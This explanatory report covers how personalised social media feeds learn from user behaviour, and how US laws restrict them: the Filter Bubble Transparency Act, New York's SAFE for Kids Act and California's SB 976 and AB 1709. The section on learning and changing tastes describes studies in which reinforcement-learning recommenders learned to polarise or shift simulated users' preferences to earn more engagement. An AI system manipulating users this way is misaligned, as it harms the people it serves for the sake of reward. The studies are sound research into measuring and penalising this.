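# Legal limits on recommender systems that adapt to individual behaviour

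## How a feed learns from behaviour and where law can intervene

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees, such as posts, videos, songs or products. Most large social media feeds use one. The software records what each person watches, skips and lingers on, and uses this record to choose what they see next. Lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and China have proposed or passed limits on this practice. The mildest let users turn personalisation off, and the strictest ban it for children. Statutes in New York and California call the feeds they regulate "addictive feeds".

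Twitter's original feed did not need a record of each user's behaviour. It listed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first, until the company introduced a ranking algorithm in 2016. By 2019, recommendations accounted for around 70 per cent of video views on YouTube and around 80 per cent of viewing hours on Netflix, according to Cobbe and Singh's *Regulating Recommending* (2019). Most social platforms sell advertising and can sell more of it when users stay longer. They therefore tend to use engagement ranking, which orders items by the predicted chance that the user will click, watch, like, comment or share. The system shows items, records the user's reactions and uses that record to choose the next items, in a cycle called the behavioural feedback loop.

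### The loop step by step

X, formerly Twitter, released the code behind its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In documentation revised in May, X (2026) names each stage of the loop by which the feed learns from behaviour.

When a user opens the app, the software fetches their recent history (likes, replies, shares) and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts from two pools: recent posts from followed accounts, and everything else on the platform. For the second pool, one model converts the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and a search picks the posts whose numbers most closely match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts, and posts with muted keywords.

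Prediction comes next. A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, estimates the probability of fifteen different reactions to each remaining post. Most are friendly or neutral: a like, a reply, a repost, a click, a follow, a "dwell" (the user pauses on the post). Four are hostile: "not interested", mute, block and report. The software combines the estimates into one number:

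Score = Σᵢ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Here P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability of reaction i and wᵢ is the weight the company gives it. Weights are positive for likes and reposts and negative for blocks, mutes and reports. The platform makes a further adjustment to stop one author from filling the screen, then shows the highest-scoring posts. It logs what the user does with them and adds this to the history that the software fetches next time.

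The weights reflect what the company counts as success. When Twitter published an earlier version of the formula in 2023, a like counted for half a retweet, a reply for 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered for 75, according to a former Facebook data scientist's reading in NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter’s open source algorithm*. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that Twitter stored the weights apart from the code because it adjusts them often, and that the published file had already changed once by the time he wrote.

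The history contains two kinds of signal. An explicit signal is information a user deliberately gives to steer the feed, such as following an account, choosing a topic or clicking "not interested". An implicit signal is something the platform infers from conduct, such as watch time, scrolling speed or a pause. Some reactions fit neither definition well. A like is deliberate, but people often mean it for the author and don't think about the ranking software. An angry reply is also deliberate, but a formula that rewards replies counts it as a reason to show the user more of the same. Anyone drafting a law based on this distinction has to decide how to classify these reactions.

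The 2023 formula appeared to leave out predictions of implicit reactions such as dwelling on a post, which Narayanan welcomed. He argued that optimising for those reactions amplifies material that people cannot help staring at but would never share. X's 2026 list includes the probability of a dwell. The company has also removed every hand-built feature from the design, so the model learns relevance only from the sequence of past engagements. A regulator can therefore restrict the data that go into the model and the reactions that count, but there is no separate setting for a user's interest in, say, car crashes that it could order X to reduce.

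European data protection law also uses the concept of profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict a person's interests or behaviour. Profiling can use explicit or implicit signals. Software that predicts further interests from a user's chosen topics is profiling, even if it never measures how long the user pauses on an item. Both kinds of signal are proxies for what a person wants. In *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, Hildebrandt (2022) argues that a recommender can only work with such proxies, that none is perfect, and that the choice among them tends to follow the interests of whoever pays for the system.

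### One user and two videos

An example with invented numbers shows how much a feed's recommendations depend on the signals it uses. A user follows only cooking accounts, several of them, but finds it hard to look away from crash footage. In each round the system has two new candidates for her, a recipe video and a crash clip, and it scores three reactions: following the account behind the video (weight +10), clicking "not interested" (weight −10) and watching to the end (weight +4).

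The system predicts a 10 per cent chance of a follow and a 2 per cent chance of "not interested" for the recipe, and chances of 1 and 6 per cent for the crash clip. On explicit signals alone, the recipe scores 10 × 0.10 − 10 × 0.02 = 0.8 and the crash clip scores 10 × 0.01 − 10 × 0.06 = −0.5. The recipe ranks first, and stays there as long as she follows and dismisses things at the same rates.

The system also uses watch time. It correctly predicts that she will finish 30 per cent of recipe videos. For crash clips it predicts 50 per cent, which is only the average for other users, and she actually finishes 90 per cent. After each round, the system moves its estimate halfway towards what it has observed.

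| Round | Predicted chance that she finishes the crash clip | Recipe score | Crash score | First place with watch time | First place on explicit signals alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 | Recipe | Recipe |
| 2 | 70% | 2.0 | 2.3 | Crash | Recipe |
| 3 | 80% | 2.0 | 2.7 | Crash | Recipe |

She has not changed any settings or followed any new accounts. She can click "not interested", but by round three the recipe returns to the top only if the predicted chance of that click rises from 6 per cent to more than 13 per cent. A real feed chooses among hundreds of candidates, so lower-ranked recipes often stop appearing at all, and the system then gathers no further evidence about them.

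A similar gap between stated and revealed interest exists on X. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 users about their personal values, using a standard scale of 19 values, and compared the answers with two feeds from each account, one of posts from accounts the user follows and one selected by the algorithm. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) attributes this to people engaging more readily with what they disagree with. The team also built a browser extension that re-ranks the feed by stated values, though Epstein cautions that this could produce feeds that only echo a person's tastes.

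### Learning a taste and changing it

The cooking enthusiast's tastes stay fixed throughout the example. She would have finished nine in ten crash clips on the first day, and only the system's estimate changes. But weeks of crash clips might also make her like them more, and the watch rate in the platform's logs would climb in much the same way. The two cases call for different responses from a legislator, because in the first the feed serves a taste the user already has, perhaps against her better judgment, while in the second it has helped create that taste. Hildebrandt holds that recommenders do create tastes, because software that optimises for lucrative preferences ends up helping to produce the preferences it mines.

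Whether a recommender has an incentive to change its users depends partly on how engineers train it. A myopic recommender picks the item with the highest expected reward now. Reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, can instead maximise total reward over a sequence, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Under that objective, an item that does badly today can still raise the total if it changes the user in a way that makes later items do better.

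*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a small simulation of a recommender that can change what its user clicks on. The recommender shows a user thirty political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking any other. Under a rule loosely based on studies of polarisation, each article from the opposing side makes the user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a ceiling of 75 per cent. If the recommender showed only left-wing articles, it would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Suppose, for illustration, that eight right-wing articles were enough to bring the user to the ceiling. Showing those eight and then 22 left-wing articles would get an average of 8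 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 clicks. A myopic system, which considers only the next click, would never do this because the first right-wing article has a 10 per cent chance of being clicked, compared with 40 per cent for a left-wing one.

A program trained with a standard reinforcement learning method did find such a route. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence testing their reactions, the second quarter showing mostly right-wing articles, and the second half showing left-wing ones. With right-wing users it did the reverse. It showed centrist articles to centrists, whom the rule could not polarise. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this behaviour "user tampering". By their definition, a system exploits tampering if, in some situation, it makes a different choice from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. They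 also report that a crude alternative, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most successful source, gained about as much reward. They see this as a further reason for concern, since repeated training settled on manipulation even though a safer policy did nearly as well. It also means that the commercial gain from manipulation was small, at least in this simulation.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) examines how to measure the changes a recommender causes in users' tastes. It represents a simulated user's taste as a vector u, an item as a vector x, and the item's value to the user as the product uᵀx. In the simulation, users with certain tastes chose less randomly than others, which made them easier to please. A system trained by reinforcement learning steered users towards those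 tastes and earned an engagement score of 7.49, against 5.71 for a myopic system, which considered only immediate engagement. Carroll and colleagues then valued the same recommendations by users' original tastes, and the reinforcement learning system scored −0.08 and the myopic one 1.99. Users of the reinforcement learning system were engaging more, but with items that were worth nothing to them by their original tastes. The myopic system also shifted users' tastes, but to a lesser degree.

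The second yardstick was the path that tastes would have taken under a random feed, a rough substitute for having no recommender. Adding both yardsticks to the training objective lowered engagement to 5.28 and raised the feed's value, judged by users' original tastes, to 6.21. A regulator could in principle ask for this kind of measurement, but there would first have to be agreement on what counts as a natural change of taste.

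Both simulations show that the incentive can exist, but not how strong it is on a working platform. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which manipulation would be advantageous, and Kasirzadeh and Evans call their simulation highly abstracted. According to *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), simulations of recommenders in general can follow a feedback loop over long periods, but their assumptions may not hold for real people.

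*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment on a short-video platform. For a randomly chosen group of users, the platform boosted clips between 1 and 5 a.m. in which celebrities urged viewers to sleep. During the campaign week, late-night use in that group rose by 14.75 per cent and overall use by 2.18 per cent, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. The researchers attribute this to the recommender having previously shown some users too little celebrity material to detect that they liked it. When the campaign showed them more, they responded, and the recommender updated. A system collects no evidence about what it does not show, which is the reverse of the problem in the recipe example. Random assignment leaves little doubt that the campaign caused the rise, but the claim that it uncovered an existing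 taste rather than creating one rests more heavily on the researchers' model of how the recommender updates. Either way, responses to a well-meant message inside a feed become training data, so a law that requires health notices but leaves the ranking alone could increase the use it is meant to reduce.

Feed algorithms can also change political attitudes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Party identification and hostility between the parties did not change. Switching from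 the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, which fits earlier null results from Facebook and Instagram. Part of the explanation is that the algorithmic feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the algorithm was turned off.

That finding makes explicit and implicit signals harder to separate. A follow is one of the most explicit signals a platform gets, but here the ranking had helped to produce it, so a feed built only on a user's declared choices can still reflect the effects of earlier ranking. The people who shifted were the quarter of the sample who had been using the chronological feed before the experiment instead of X's default, so they may differ from other users. The experiment also does not show that X's system learned to shift opinions because it was rewarded for doing so, since the shift could have been a by-product.

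Evidence from YouTube is even more mixed. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one audit that found a filter bubble, strongest for right-leaning users, and another, covering 800 political channels, that found the recommender favoured mainstream and politically neutral videos over radical ones. The case for legal limits can therefore rest on the better-supported observation that feeds detect and cater to tastes users never asked them to serve, and does not depend on proof that feeds create those tastes.

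### The case for regulating recommending

Most proposals for internet regulation in the 2010s dealt with what content a platform must filter or take down. Cobbe and Singh argued in 2019 that this was the wrong target for many problems. A conspiracy video with ten viewers becomes a matter of public policy when a recommender shows it to a large audience and places similar videos beside it. They illustrated the danger of ranking by engagement with the example of a driver who slows down to stare at an accident. A system that detects this habit might infer that "everything should be car crashes".

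Cobbe and Singh's legal argument starts from the E-Commerce Directive, the EU law that then governed the liability of online intermediaries. It protected companies from liability for transmitting, caching and hosting other people's material, provided their role was technical, automatic and passive. Companies use recommenders to control what people see, so Cobbe and Singh concluded that this protection did not cover recommending and that no other specific rule governed it. They proposed extending the protection to what they call open recommending, in which the system draws on whatever users upload, but only for platforms that meet certain duties. Services such as Netflix would not be protected, because they select their own catalogue.

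Under this approach, the reply to the free speech objection is that the right to post lawful material does not include a right to have a company's software amplify it. That reply works only if ranking counts as business conduct and not as the platform's own speech. Cobbe and Singh's plan also retains some of the difficulty of regulating content, because one of its duties is to keep certain lawful material, such as health disinformation, out of recommendations, and they concede that such categories are hard to define. A limit on behavioural signals avoids the need to define them, because it applies in the same way whatever a video contains.

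### Seven degrees of restriction

The available limits can be ranked roughly from light to severe. A rule can combine several of them, and a light limit that applies to everyone may affect more people than a severe one that applies only to children.

1. Disclosure. The platform must tell users or regulators which signals it uses and what it optimises for, and the loop carries on. There is a real gap in knowledge to fill: in one study that Cobbe and Singh cite, 62.5 per cent of Facebook users did not know that the company's software was selecting their News Feed. But they warn that information without control may do little for the user. Narayanan adds that code reveals less than the input signals and the definition of engagement, and that nobody can read the effects of the loop off either one without experiments.

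2. An off switch. Personalisation runs until the user turns it off. Everything then depends on how many people find the switch and use it. When the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues began, 76 per cent of participants were on the algorithmic feed, which was X's default. Inertia would explain that figure, and so would a liking for the feed.

3. Off by default. Personalisation waits until the user asks for it. Cobbe and Singh recommended this, along with an easy way back out. In a later essay Cobbe (2022), also titled *Regulating Recommending*, was less hopeful about consent: she expected platforms to manipulate the choice, as they do with privacy settings, and concluded that the law must also protect people who click "yes".

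4. Parental consent. For a minor, the power to turn personalisation on passes to a parent. The platform now has to know who is a minor, which calls for age assurance, meaning any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. Adults may have to go through the check as well.

5. A bar on certain signals. The feed may still adapt, but only to permitted information, for instance to follows and chosen topics but not to watch time. Such a rule needs careful drafting. If a platform merely sets the weight on dwelling to zero, past pauses can still influence the predicted probability of a like, because the model estimates every reaction from the same history. An effective bar has to keep the forbidden data out of the predictions as well as out of the final sum.

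6. A ban for an age group. Below a certain age nobody receives a behavioural feed, whatever the child or the parent prefers. Age assurance matters even more here, since no one can consent their way around a mistake.

7. A ban for everyone. Cobbe and Singh stop short of this. They would prohibit open recommending only for companies that repeatedly fail in their duties, and only until those companies show that they can comply.

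Even after the last step, users could still search, browse, share links and read posts from the accounts they follow in chronological order. A platform could also offer a non-profiled feed that ranks items by overall popularity. That would end the individual loop but not the collective one, because the ranking would still depend on everyone's combined clicks, and crash footage may do well there too. Cobbe describes a second loop, in which platforms pay video creators according to engagement, so creators produce more of whatever the ranking has rewarded. Users who leave the personalised feed still choose from the videos these creators make.

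## How two American texts separate chosen settings from inferred behaviour

A law that restricts behavioural feeds but not user settings needs a test for telling the two apart. Under the Filter Bubble Transparency Act, a federal bill first introduced in the Senate in 2019 and never passed by Congress, the test is whether the user supplied the data in order to shape the feed. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which became law in 2024, covers almost any use of personal information in a social feed and then lists exceptions. The two approaches give the same result for watch time and for followed accounts but differ on several other signals, and likes are hard to classify under either.

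### The Filter Bubble Transparency Act

The legal blog Password Protected (2019) explains that the bill takes its name from Eli Pariser's book *The Filter Bubble*, which argues that personalised search results can trap people among views they already hold. Senator John Thune presented the bill as a measure for "transparency and consumer control", according to *Senators Propose Alternative to Opaque Algorithms* by the privacy organisation EPIC. EPIC pointed out that companies would still not have to reveal their algorithms.

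A later version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Filter Bubble Transparency Act* (2021), sets out the test in detail. It defines "user-specific data" as information about a person or device that "would not necessarily be true of every individual or device". This includes a birthday, a list of followed accounts and a pause over a video. An "opaque algorithm" orders or presents information using user-specific data that the user did not expressly provide for that purpose, while an "input-transparent algorithm" uses only user-specific data that the user expressly provided for that purpose, or none at all.

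These labels describe where the data come from and have little to do with whether anyone can understand the program. A one-line rule that puts a user's most-watched channels at the top would be labelled opaque, even though it is easy to understand.

The bill treats search terms, filters, saved preferences, current location, and the accounts and channels a user follows as data the user expressly provides. It excludes the device's history, including past searches, past locations, purchases and how the person has used the device. It also excludes inferences about the user, even if the platform draws them from expressly provided data. The platform could therefore show the cooking enthusiast posts from the accounts she follows, but it could not use those follows to conclude that she would enjoy restaurant documentaries.

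Without the rule on inferences, a platform could collect only a user's follows and still build a detailed profile. But the rule is hard to apply to ranking software, because any estimate that a user will click on a post is arguably an inference about that user. On a strict reading, the input-transparent feed could sort by date, overall popularity or the user's own filters, but could not predict anything about the user. A looser reading would forbid only stored conclusions such as "interested in cars". The bill never became law, so no court has had to decide between these readings.

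The bill would impose light duties. A platform with an opaque algorithm would have to notify users the first time they encounter it, and users could permanently dismiss the notice. The platform would also have to offer an input-transparent version and display a prominent icon for switching wherever the opaque one appears. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, would treat violations as unfair or deceptive practices. The bill covers adults and children and applies to any public-facing website or app, including search engines. It exempts platforms whose operator has no more than 500 employees, averages under $50 million in annual receipts and handles the data of fewer than a million people. It also exempts platforms that exist solely for non-profit research. The notice and switch duties would not apply to a search engine that uses another company's index and whose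 operator has fewer than 1,000 employees.

This is disclosure combined with an off switch, and the opaque version could remain the default for everyone.

LegiScan's *Filter Bubble Transparency Act* (2021) records that the House bill went to a subcommittee in November 2021 and did not advance further. Its main ideas were then included in the Kids Online Safety Act, a broader bill to protect minors. *Kids Online Safety Act, Sec. 13 ("Filter Bubble Transparency")* (2023), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, describes a version that would also have stopped platforms from discriminating against people who chose the alternative feed. AGORA's *Kids Online Safety Act, Title II (Filter Bubble Transparency)* (2024) describes a later version. AGORA lists both as defunct.

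The *Algorithmic Transparency and Choice Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), a discussion draft from November, keeps the "expressly provided" test but applies it only to minors with accounts on platforms for user-generated content. The input-transparent feed would be the default, and minors could switch to the personalised one without asking a parent. Platforms would also have to disclose which quantities their systems optimise, such as time spent, and roughly how much each one counts. X, for example, would have to describe the weights in its scoring formula in general terms, although companies could withhold trade secrets and confidential business information.

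The draft contains no age check and no method for platforms to determine whether a user is a minor. It would also bar states from enforcing laws that cover the same requirements. If Congress passed it in that form, New York might lose its own rule on feeds, which gives parents control over the switch.

### Letting users choose each input

An off switch lets people choose between two complete feeds. A proposal for user-configurable features would instead let them decide which kinds of data a recommender may use in each feed, and the law would set how finely platforms must divide that data into separate options. The cooking enthusiast could leave her follows and "not interested" clicks on and turn watch time off, which would have been enough to keep the recipes in first place in the earlier example.

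The proposal is attractive because nobody has to give up the service or accept a feed with no personalisation, and no ranking method becomes illegal. But it has a large gap: it allows a system to infer what a user has withheld. If someone refused to share their income but left location on, the platform could still guess their income from their location. The Filter Bubble Transparency Act closes that gap for the input-transparent feed by excluding all inferences.

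Supporters have pointed to cookie consent under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, as evidence that governments can pass rules of this kind. Critics see the same example as a warning, because cookie banners interrupt people on site after site and data protection duties impose costs and uncertain liability on organisations that lawmakers hardly had in mind. An event organiser, for instance, may hesitate to use complaints about attendees when deciding whom to admit, for fear of having to show those attendees the complaints.

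One option is to put the controls in a settings menu, let the platform choose the defaults and exempt small companies. That would remove the interruptions, but it would leave most of the outcome to the platform, since people who never open the menu would keep the defaults. Platforms would also lose advertising revenue, and if they made up for it by showing more advertisements to users who share less, those users would lose time because of their choice.

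### New York's definition of an addictive feed

The statement of intent in the New York State Senate's *Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids act* (2023) contrasts explicit signals, or users' "deliberate choices" such as likes and follows, with implicit signals that users may not notice giving, such as how long they look at an item. The act's binding definition does not make this distinction, whereas the EU KIDS Act bars implicit signals for minors.

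A feed is addictive under the Act if it presents multiple pieces of media that users created or shared, and the service recommends, selects or prioritises them "in whole or in part" using information associated with the user or the user's device. Media means text, images or video, so a feed of only audio appears to fall outside the definition. A catalogue that a streaming service selects itself also appears to fall outside, because users did not create or share it. The state does not have to prove that a particular feed causes compulsive use.

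Eight exceptions follow, and a platform may combine them:

- (a) Temporary information. A feed may use information that the service does not persistently associate with the user or device, provided it does not concern earlier interactions with other users' media. A visitor's present city, used once and then discarded, would seem to qualify.
- (b) Settings and hardware. This covers privacy and accessibility settings that the user selects, and technical information about the device, such as screen size.
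- (c) Requests and subscriptions. The user may "expressly and unambiguously" request a specific item, posts from an author they have subscribed to, or posts in a page or group they have subscribed to.
- (d) Requests to block or reorder. The user may ask the service to block, promote or demote the material described in (c).
- (e) Direct and private communications.
- (f) Search results, if the service selects them only in response to a specific search.
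- (g) The next item in an existing sequence from the same source, such as the next part of a video series.
- (h) Selection that is necessary to comply with the Act itself.

Exceptions (c) and (d) apply only if the platform does not also rank the material using other personal information that the Act does not permit. A feed of posts from the cooking accounts a teenager follows, newest first, is exempt. If the platform moves up the accounts whose videos she usually finishes, that single forbidden input makes the feed addictive in the legal sense, even though she chose every account in it.

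The definition applies to a whole service "or a portion thereof", so if an app has separate tabs for followed accounts and personalised content, a minor can use the first freely while the second stays closed. A single feed that blends the two can't be divided this way.

New York's exceptions mention specific items, authors, pages and groups, but not topics. This omission is odd, because picking "cooking" from a menu is an explicit choice, and the federal bill would probably accept it as a saved preference. Under New York's Act, a feed that stores that choice and uses it to show cooking videos from strangers appears to count as an addictive feed. A platform could perhaps avoid this by organising the topic as a page or group to which users subscribe.

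### The same signals under both texts

In the table, "restricted" means that using the signal triggers the law's duties. Under the federal bill, the platform must provide the notice and the switch. In New York, it must establish that the user is an adult or obtain a parent's consent. The entries are interpretations of the wording, since no court has ruled on these questions.

| Signal | Filter Bubble Transparency Act (2021 House text) | SAFE for Kids Act |
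|---|---|---|
| Followed account | Allowed | Allowed for showing that account's posts, under (c) |
| Search term | Allowed for the current search; search history restricted | Allowed for the results of that search, under (f); restricted if it later shapes the feed |
| Like | Unclear | Restricted, on the most natural reading |
| Watch time | Restricted | Restricted |
| "Not interested" click | Probably allowed as a filter or preference; inferences from it restricted | Allowed for blocking that item, under (d); restricted for demoting similar ones |
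| Language setting | Allowed as a saved preference | Probably allowed under (b), though the Act does not mention language |
| Location | Current location allowed; past locations restricted | Allowed under (a) if the service does not keep it with the user's profile; otherwise restricted |
| Age flag | Allowed for blocking age-restricted material | Allowed under (h) where compliance requires it |

The two tests can treat location differently. A user who enters her home town in her profile to see local posts has expressly provided it, so the federal bill allows the platform to use it. In New York, the same entry is persistent information about the user, so the exception for temporary information does not apply. Neither text lets a platform use age freely, for instance to recommend what other fifteen-year-olds are watching.

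A like is hard to classify under the federal bill because the test depends on the user's purpose. The bill accepts data that expresses a desire to receive information, but only if the user supplied it for the purpose of ranking. Users press the like button deliberately, but they often mean the like for the post's author, and the platform records the same click either way. A history of likes could also count as a history of device interaction, which the bill excludes. The 2025 draft leaves less room for argument because it requires a "clear desire" to receive particular information, and a like concerns a post the user has already received.

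New York's rules lead more firmly, though indirectly, to the conclusion that a like has the same legal effect as a pause. The statement of intent classes a like as a deliberate choice, but a like is also a previous interaction with another user's media, so the exception for temporary information does not apply. Exceptions (c) and (d) do not apply either, because they require an express and unambiguous request, and a like is not one. Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* (2026) supports this reading, because its summary of the final rules describes a feed as addictive if it draws on the user's previous interactions with user-generated content.

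That means the state does not have to work out what people mean when they press the like button. But it also means a teenager needs a parent's consent to steer her feed by liking recipes. Relabelling the button "show me more like this" would make her request clearer, but she would still need consent because she would be asking for a type of material, and the exceptions cover only specific items and subscribed sources.

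### Parental consent and overnight notifications

A platform may give a minor an addictive feed with verifiable consent from a parent or guardian. According to ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), under the final rules the platform must first tell the minor that the law requires parental consent and get the minor's agreement to contact the parent. It must then identify itself to the parent, explain that the child can use the service without the addictive feed, and use a method reasonably likely to reach the real parent. The Act does not require platforms to give parents access to the child's account or data.

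If the parent refuses or never answers, the platform cannot deny the minor access. The Act also forbids the platform to degrade the service or charge more for it, except as compliance requires. According to the official announcement quoted in Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect*, minors will see posts from accounts they follow or otherwise select, in a set sequence such as chronological order, instead of the personalised feed. The statute is somewhat more permissive, because its definition does not cover a feed that ranks posts by overall popularity, which uses no information about the individual user.

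Under the Act, parents can only allow or refuse an addictive feed, and they have no right to a feed that uses likes but not watch time.

A separate rule bars platforms from sending minors notifications about an addictive feed between midnight and 6 a.m. Eastern time unless a parent has consented to them. It does not cover unrelated notifications, so a platform can still alert a minor to a friend's direct message at 2 a.m. It also does not restrict the feed itself, so a teenager whose parent has allowed personalisation can open the app during those hours and see the usual ranking.

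### The final rules of July 2026

The Act left the details to the state's attorney general, Letitia James, who released the final rules on 28 July 2026. The Act covers only platforms where an addictive feed is a significant part of the service. The rules set the threshold for this at 20 per cent of the time that monthly active users spend on the platform, measured over any six-month period. If users average an hour a day on an app, the threshold is 12 minutes in personalised feeds. Because the measure counts all users, a service could in principle stay below the threshold even if its teenagers spent most of their time in the personalised feed.

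The rules allow platforms above the threshold to use three kinds of age assurance. Age estimation analyses a physical or behavioural characteristic, for example in a selfie or voice recording. Age inference uses other verified information, such as existing activity on the platform or a validated email address. Age verification relies on identity documents or official records. PoliticsNY's *Hochul and AG James announce final rules* (2026) lists government identification, image or video checks, and cross-checking of email addresses and phone numbers as examples. Platforms must offer at least one method that does not need government identification, including for appeals.

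An accredited outside body must test and certify each method every year. The central measure is the false positive rate, the share of minors whom the method wrongly classifies as adults. Biometric Update reports maximum rates of 0.1 per cent for children up to 7, 1 per cent for ages 8 to 13, 2 per cent for ages 14 and 15, and 8 per cent for 16-year-olds, and ZwillGen reports a maximum of 15 per cent for 17-year-olds.

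Limiting how often the method takes minors for adults makes it take more adults for minors. Suppose a selfie tool's estimates form a bell curve around a person's true age, with a standard deviation of three years (an invented figure). To let through no more than 15 per cent of 17-year-olds, the platform would have to accept only people whose estimated age is above 17 + 1.04 × 3, or about 20.1. Letting through no more than 2 per cent of 15-year-olds would raise the cutoff to 15 + 2.05 × 3, or about 21.2. The tool would then reject roughly 65 per cent of 20-year-olds and 10 per cent of 25-year-olds, who would have to prove their age in another way. A more accurate tool would reject fewer adults, but most of those rejected would still be young.

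Net Influencer's *New York Sets January 2027 Deadline* reports that the rules take effect on 25 January 2027 and that each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $5,000. The attorney general can also seek damages and the surrender of profits, and can ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data. But the attorney general cannot sue under the Act until 180 days after it takes effect, which would be 24 July 2027.

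### Checking everyone's age to protect minors

A platform cannot identify minors without also checking the age of adults who want to keep a personalised feed. The Act therefore makes it unlawful to give anyone in New York an addictive feed until the platform has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor, or has a parent's consent.

NetChoice, a technology trade group, objects that every user must first hand over sensitive identifying information, which companies must then store, creating a target for thieves and a means of tracking people. The New York Civil Liberties Union thinks the Act probably breaches the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It argues that careful rules cannot fix all of the Act's faults, and in its comments attributes some of them to the limits of current technology.

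New York answers the privacy objection mainly with safeguards. Platforms may use information they collect for an age check only for that check and must delete it immediately afterwards, unless state or federal law requires them to keep it. The choice of methods is meant to protect people who have no identity document or do not want to show one. The state maintains that the law addresses the way certain feeds and notifications keep children on platforms, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026). Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group that campaigned for the Act, strongly supported the final rules.

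NetChoice overstates its case when it includes every user. An adult who is content with chronological posts from followed accounts needs no age check, and a platform that can infer age from data it already holds may not have to ask for anything new. But the exception to the deletion rule is broader than it appears. According to Inside Privacy's summary, platforms must keep some records for at least five years, including the user's age status, the method that confirmed it and the date. Even if a selfie is deleted, a record that a particular person passed or failed an age check remains. Losing that record would be much less dangerous than losing a passport scan, but it would still carry some risk.

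Age inference appeals to people who dislike showing documents, because the platform uses their existing activity to predict whether they are children. But this is also profiling, which the Act restricts when it is used to choose videos. A platform that stopped collecting behavioural data altogether would have less to infer from and might need to ask more people for a selfie or an identity card. New York's legislators accepted age inference, and their statement of intent gives the use of existing data as an example of a reasonable method.

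Minors may also lose out, since a feed of followed accounts rarely introduces them to anyone new. Kalau (2026), in *New York's SAFE for Kids rules will restrict addictive algorithmic feeds*, cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 70 per cent of young adults said they get political news because they happen to come across it. The figure covers young adults, not schoolchildren, and does not show how much of that news came from personalised recommendations. Minors can still use search and shared links.

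NetChoice sued James in federal court in New York City on 23 November 2026 to stop the state from enforcing the Act. NetChoice alleges that the Act burdens adults' privacy and that New York is interfering with how platforms arrange speech. It has brought a similar challenge in California, whose law defines an addictive feed in much the same way.

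## California's two laws and the free speech challenge

California has two laws on personalised feeds for children. SB 976, from 2024, lets parents decide whether to allow these feeds, as New York's Act does. AB 1709, from 2026, bans them for everyone under 16, even if their parents consent. Google, Meta and TikTok have challenged both laws under the First Amendment, arguing that choosing what each user sees is speech. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Jose ruled that it probably is not speech. His reasoning does not depend on the user's age, so the appeal also matters for any law that would cover adults.

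### From parental consent to a ban

The governor approved SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, on 20 September 2024, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB976* (2024). The Act defines an addictive feed in nearly the same words as New York's law. A platform may not give one to a user it knows to be under 18 unless a parent has given verifiable consent. From 1 January 2027, a platform without that consent will have to determine that the user is an adult, under regulations from the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, even if it does not know the user to be a minor.

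SB 976 also sets defaults that only a parent can change. A child with permission to use a personalised feed can use it for only one hour a day. The default feed may not use any information about the child except age, and the account is private, so only people connected to the child can see or respond to posts. Courts have blocked three other rules in the Act, which required platforms to hide the number of likes on a post, stop notifications at certain hours, and report each year how many minors used the platform and how many parents had opted out.

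AB 1709 passed the state Senate 39 to 0, according to Common Sense Media (2026), a co-sponsor of the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1709* (2026), forbids platforms from providing an "addictive feature" to anyone under 16. It lists two such features, addictive feeds and autoplay, and allows the attorney general to add others by regulation.

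| | SB 976 | AB 1709 |
|---|---|---|
| Children covered | Under 18 | Under 16 |
| Personalised feed | Allowed with a parent's consent | Banned |
| Autoplay | No separate ban | Banned |
| Child's account | Allowed, private by default | Allowed if it has neither feature; otherwise the platform must delete it |
| Duty to check age | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |

AB 1709 does not repeal SB 976, so parental consent will still count for 16- and 17-year-olds, but it will have no effect for a 14-year-old. A feed that shows a 14-year-old posts from the cooking accounts she follows, newest first, would otherwise be exempt, but under AB 1709 it loses its exemption if the videos play automatically.

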